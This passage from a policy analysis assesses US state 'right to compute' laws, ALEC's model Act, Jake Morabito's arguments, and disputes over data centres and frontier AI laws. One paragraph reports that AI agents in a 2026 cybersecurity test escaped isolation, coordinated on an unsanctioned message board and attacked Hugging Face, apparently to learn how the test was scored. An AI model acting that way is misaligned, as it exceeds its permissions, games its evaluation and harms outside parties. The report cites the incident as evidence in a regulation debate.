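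The R Street Institute article predicted early in 2026 that more states would follow, mainly because ALEC now had a model to offer. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) recommends the policy to legislators and refers them to both Montana's law and ALEC's version. But Barkley and Chinault's spring 2026 list has only four states: Montana, Ohio, South Carolina and New Hampshire. Both are committed supporters of the policy and would probably have listed any others they knew of. The 2027 sessions, most of which open in January, will be a better test of ALEC's influence, because many legislatures had little time to draft a bill between August 2025 and their 2026 sessions.

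### What has the law done in Montana?

CubCloud's suit against Missoula is the only known court case that relies on Montana's Act. There is no known court ruling on the Act, attorney general's opinion about it, or rule withdrawn because of it.

Missoula County adopted Montana's first county moratorium on data centres despite the Act. Commissioners approved it unanimously in July 2026 after more than two dozen people urged them to, Montana Public Radio reported in *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development* (2026). It stops new and expanding data centres for up to a year while the county revises its regulations. Fairbanks reports in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* that the county cited public health and the environment. The moratorium doesn't cover the city of Missoula, so CubCloud's case won't directly decide whether it is valid.

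Other data centre disputes have involved different laws. In Yellowstone County, commissioners asked a district court whether voters could lawfully adopt a proposed requirement for a public vote on each data centre. The petition then failed because it missed the signature deadline, which a 2025 election law had made earlier, States Newsroom reported. The court upheld the county's decision to invalidate it. Butte-Silver Bow also changed the deadline for a data centre initiative that was already under way.

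Campaigners have gone to the state's utility commission to fight NorthWestern Energy's plans to supply large data centres. Earthjustice's *Groups Challenge Montana PSC Order That Shields Data Center Plans* sets out their case on public access to the plans and the risk of higher bills for existing customers.

The Act may have had more effect than these disputes suggest, because a county attorney could advise against a new rule on account of it without leaving any public record. Opponents of data centres are also turning to the state legislature. When Missoula County adopted its moratorium, Commissioner Josh Slotnick told the crowd to put "the same pressure on the Legislature". Montana's legislators next meet in January 2027 and could amend the Act then.

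## How does Jake Morabito argue for it, and how strong is the argument?

Jake Morabito argues that states are writing too many AI bills and that the cost of complying falls hardest on small firms. He thinks existing law already covers most of the harms people fear from AI. Where it doesn't, he wants legislators to target harmful conduct rather than the technology itself. He concludes that government should have to prove that a restriction on computing is needed.

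Morabito made this case briefly in *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*, which he wrote in January 2026 for the House committee considering HB 1124. A month later he made it at length in his *State AI Policy Toolkit*, a guide for legislators. ALEC later published his article *The Case for the Right to Compute*, after Ballotpedia featured the model Act in a series on data centres and AI.

### What the bill counts show

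Morabito told the committee that legislators had filed more than 2,000 bills since 2022 to regulate AI, automation or algorithms "in some form". His Toolkit gives yearly figures, which combine ALEC's counts with those of Politico Pro, MultiState and a University of North Carolina research centre.

| Year | AI bills introduced | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 130, in 23 states | At least 20 |
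| 2024 | Over 600, in at least 45 states | Nearly 100 |
| 2025 | Well over 1,000, in all 50 states | About 118 |

Legislators' interest in AI has grown, but most AI bills fail, and the share that passes fell from about 15 percent in 2023 to under 12 percent in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of bills rose by more than half, while the number of new laws rose by only about a fifth.

The totals are also a poor measure of how burdensome the laws are. ALEC counted bills that mainly regulate or study AI, so a study committee counts as much as a licensing regime. When Montana enacted SB 212 in April 2025, MultiState was tracking 986 AI bills. The other new laws in MultiState's roundup that week were mostly bans on sexual deepfakes, along with a study committee in Maryland and rules for government's own use of AI in Arkansas. ALEC has its own model bills against sexual deepfakes, and elsewhere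 in the Toolkit Morabito approvingly notes that at least 46 states have passed such laws. So some of the "staggering" activity he warns about is legislation ALEC called for. He does admit that the count depends on how one defines AI.

A bigger problem is that the Act can't stop legislatures from passing these bills. It mainly restrains agencies and local governments, whose rules the counts don't include.

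### Who pays for compliance?

The reasoning about small firms is sound but limited. A risk assessment costs about the same to write whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand, so it takes a larger share of the small company's budget. Morabito's main example is Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which put duties on everyone from the developer of an AI tool to the business that uses it. He quotes Governor Jared Polis, who signed the law while expressing "concerns about the impact" on industry. Morabito doesn't estimate what any small firm would have to spend.

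Legislators can also exempt small firms. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, excused many businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York's RAISE Act also targets the largest developers. ALEC's *The Nationwide Reaction to New York's Novel Data Center Moratorium*, an article listed under Morabito's name, claims that the RAISE Act "significantly burdens small and medium-sized entrepreneurs". The claim is wrong about the law's direct duties. Developers might pass some costs on to smaller customers, but the article doesn't argue that.

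Exemptions don't fully solve the problem, because they differ from state to state. A small firm that sells in twenty states still has to find out which laws exempt it. Morabito's complaint about "growing legal complexity" is strongest here, but a right to compute in one state wouldn't simplify the laws of the other nineteen.

### Existing law, and conduct instead of tools

Fraud is illegal whether the person committing it uses a telephone or a chatbot. Morabito builds on this with another ALEC model policy, under which illegal discrimination stays illegal whatever tool someone uses. He also quotes Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying that "novel tools are not exempt from existing rules." This is a good answer to anyone who thinks existing laws don't apply to AI.

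Existing law works less well when victims can't see what happened to them. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring program may have a legal claim but may never learn that the program existed, let alone get evidence that it was biased. Mandatory assessments like Colorado's can produce that evidence. Lawsuits also come only after the harm. The Toolkit's own timeline includes the 2025 suits that families brought under existing law against Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of two teenagers.

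Morabito accepts that existing law has gaps, and offers the model bills on deepfakes as "surgical" repairs. He also praises a 2025 Utah law on mental health chatbots, which followed a study by the state's AI office. That law regulates one kind of AI product, so in practice he will accept rules about tools if someone has studied the problem first. ALEC has also honoured a Michigan legislator for a law that limits pupils' use of phones, which are computing tools too, in schools. The Act wouldn't threaten either law, because legislatures passed both.

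Governments regularly regulate both conduct and tools. Traffic law punishes reckless driving and also requires working brakes, because some crashes happen without a reckless driver. Morabito's examples nearly all involve criminals, so they offer little evidence on whether AI needs similar safety requirements to prevent accidents.

### Who should carry the burden of proof?

Morabito says the right to compute would force government to justify new burdens "before they can take effect", but the Act creates no advance review. A new rule applies until someone sues and a court blocks it. CubCloud, for example, sued Missoula after the city had changed its zoning.

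ALEC Action overstates the change in a different way, by contrasting the Act with a system in which citizens must "petition agency bureaucrats" to show that a technology is lawful. Americans don't generally need permission to buy a server or use a chatbot. The Act would change who carries the burden of proof once a rule is challenged in court.

There is a respectable argument for that change. Victims of a visible scandal complain to their legislators, but people who would have benefited from a product that regulation kept off the market don't, because they never find out what they lost. Legislators may therefore regulate too early and too much, and putting the burden of proof on government would push the other way. Morabito comes close to this argument when he warns that broad rules could seal off AI's benefits "before they can ever be fully realized". But people whom a safety rule saves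 from a disaster don't find out either. The argument supports making government show its evidence, but it doesn't settle how much evidence to demand.

### Does the Act mainly protect large companies?

Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* says these laws have arrived "conveniently" as some of the world's biggest corporations race to build data centres. Morabito answers that the right to compute is not "a blank check for technology companies or bad actors", and points to the compelling interests the Act lists.

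Morabito is right that the Act gives nobody immunity for fraud, but he overstates what the list covers. He says it includes "monitoring the risk management practices" at critical infrastructure. ALEC's text mentions only ensuring that an AI-controlled facility "develops a risk management policy", not checking whether the operator follows it. ALEC Action goes further than Morabito and writes that the definitions "explicitly permit" rules against scams and deepfakes, although such rules would still have to be necessary and narrowly tailored.

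The companies that build large data centres have the most to gain from a right to compute, because many governments now want to restrict those centres, while few restrict what people do on their laptops. Barkley and Chinault say in *Right to Compute Explained* that the right is "not just about large AI models or tech companies" and that it protects researchers and entrepreneurs. The first known lawsuit fits their description, since CubCloud's equipment fills only part of one building.

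Larger firms can also afford to sue under the Act. A lawsuit, like a compliance report, costs a small firm proportionately more, and the Act doesn't reimburse the winner's legal costs. Morabito's own point about fixed costs therefore counts against his remedy, because a small firm without a sponsor like CubCloud's might not be able to afford to enforce its right.

### Harms that nobody has seen yet

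Morabito's argument is weakest on severe risks. Morabito testified that government should concentrate on "tangible, proven threats" and face a high bar for anything beyond "clear, proven concerns". That is reasonable for scams, because the first cases are bad but limited, and legislators can learn from them. But waiting for the first case is a poor way to gather evidence about a harm that could kill thousands of people.

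Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI accident costing $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, and that a safety rule would halve that chance. The rule would prevent about $50 million a year in expected losses. But in almost every year, no accident would happen with or without the rule, and a regulator would have no proven harm to point to.

The Act's wording leaves more room for precautionary restrictions than Morabito's summary suggests. It requires a restriction to be "demonstrably necessary", but the restriction doesn't have to follow a proven harm. The interests it lists include preventing nuisances and making infrastructure operators plan for risks, and the second makes sense only as a precaution. A court could accept good evidence of a danger that hasn't yet materialised as grounds for a restriction.

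It is unclear how good the evidence would have to be. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck it down. The state had studies linking the games to aggression, but the Court held that government bears the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". A year earlier, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Court gave considerable weight to the federal government's predictions about terrorism. A state agency regulating AI would probably get less deference, because it couldn't claim the federal government's authority over national security. If a state court followed *Brown*, an agency relying on disputed forecasts about AI could well lose.

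Morabito seems untroubled by this. The Toolkit urges lawmakers not to rely on "hypothetical fears or science-fiction narratives". But ALEC's model Act says that technology industry leaders fear "a high risk to public health and safety" from some powerful computing. Legislators who adopted the model would be endorsing that concern as a reason for the law. Morabito also writes that human oversight of AI "will remain essential for the foreseeable future", yet ALEC's model doesn't require any, even for AI used at a dam.

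In July 2026, five months after the Toolkit came out, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

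This incident shows the problem with waiting for proof, though it was not a catastrophe and doesn't prove that one is coming. In June, a rule requiring developers to contain their agents during tests would have seemed like a response to science fiction. By August, a documented case supported such a rule, but the danger had existed before anyone documented it.

Morabito could fairly answer that existing law is dealing with the incident. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the state sued the company in November. If California wins, other developers will have a strong reason to be careful. But the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter harms too large for any company to pay for.

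### How would laws on frontier AI fare?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. A right-to-compute statute couldn't override a frontier law passed after it, but applying its test to such laws is still informative because Morabito offers the test as a standard for good policy and an agency might issue similar rules.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's law also relies mainly on safety plans and incident reports. Duties like these would probably pass the Act's test. They leave developers free to build and run their models, so a court might find that they barely restrict computing. A developer fighting a licence or a ban would also propose such duties as the milder alternative. They are most vulnerable on free expression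 grounds, since a developer could object to having to publish statements about its own products. Any similar duties in Illinois's law should fare about the same.

A California proposal to cap the computing power used for self-improving AI would be much harder to defend. It would directly limit how much computing someone may use, and nobody can point to a past disaster caused by AI that improved itself. Opponents would say that audits, incident reports or a duty to pause could address the risk with less restriction. The state's best reply is that all of those depend on people noticing a problem in time to act, and AI might improve itself too quickly for that. A judge who found this convincing could uphold the cap under the Act's wording, but the cap would fail Morabito's "proven harms" standard however good the forecasts were.

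### New York's moratorium and the November elections

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that made New York the first state to pause large new data centres. The order suspends discretionary environmental permits for building or expanding them, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Hochul's office says the pause will last up to a year, but the order sets no such limit. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* reports that the order applies to projects needing more than 50 megawatts of electricity, and that the large projects waiting to join the state's grid need over 12,000 megawatts in total.

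ALEC's article on the moratorium calls it a freeze on "new data centers" and doesn't mention the threshold. It instead recommends Oklahoma's new law, which makes data centres pay for the infrastructure upgrades they need and requires developers to notify communities early. The article also notes that New York ranks last for economic outlook in an ALEC index, which isn't independent evidence.

The Oklahoma comparison is still Morabito's best argument against the moratorium. If a state can protect electricity customers by charging data centres for their upgrades, a total pause looks broader than necessary. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reported that even Hochul and President Trump agree that companies should pay for the energy they demand. But New York is also studying water, air quality and noise, which paying for power lines doesn't address.

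If New York had adopted the model Act, Governor Hochul's order would have been open to challenge because it comes from the executive branch. The order's open-ended duration would have hurt the state's case, and its threshold would have helped. But the state might still have imposed a moratorium through legislation. According to ALEC, legislators had sent Hochul a separate moratorium package weeks earlier, which the Act couldn't have stopped.

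The politics became harder on 3 November, when opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. ALEC published Morabito's response as *After a Rebuke at the Ballot Box, What's Next for State Data Center Policy?* He opens by asking whether AI and data centres had an outsized effect on the election.

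The polls are mixed on that. Mills quotes Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, who found that only 1 percent of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which a majority called data centres a top issue. The most likely explanation is that voters can care about several issues but choose a candidate based on one. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

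PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) also reports that Democrats who took hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. If Ohio's right-to-compute bill lapses in December, its sponsors would have to introduce a new one under a governor who campaigned on a hard line on data centres.

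This matters for Morabito because the Act depends on state legislators overruling local governments on an issue where local voters have strong views. Some states have done this to get more housing built. Reason, a libertarian magazine, would like state preemption to work, but its *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) doubts that it will rescue anything as unpopular as data centres. ALEC appears to be adjusting to the opposition. A legislator has submitted a draft model policy, ALEC's *Digital Infrastructure & Ratepayer and Resource Protection Accord*, whose title refers to the kind of protection worried residents are asking for.

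### Federalism and Trump's national framework

ALEC lists federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states, among its founding principles. Yet ALEC Action told New Hampshire's senators that the right to compute was "squarely in line" with President Trump's National Policy Framework for AI. In that framework, the administration asks Congress to preempt state AI laws, as The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) explains.

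The two positions are partly compatible. A state that adopts the Act chooses to limit its own government, which is an ordinary use of state power, and the result is the light regulation that Trump wants. ALEC can also argue that AI products cross state lines and that the Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce. In the Toolkit, Morabito reports on the preemption fight and refers to "problematic state AI laws", but he doesn't say how much state law Congress should override.

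He needs to, because the choice affects the rest of his case. The Toolkit promises legislators that good policy can make their state a hub for AI. If Congress imposed the same light rules everywhere, Montana would lose much of that advantage, and California's voters would lose the power to choose differently. A future Congress could also use the same authority to regulate AI strictly. ALEC's model disclaims any effect on federal law, so a federal licence for large AI models would bind people in Montana as well as California.
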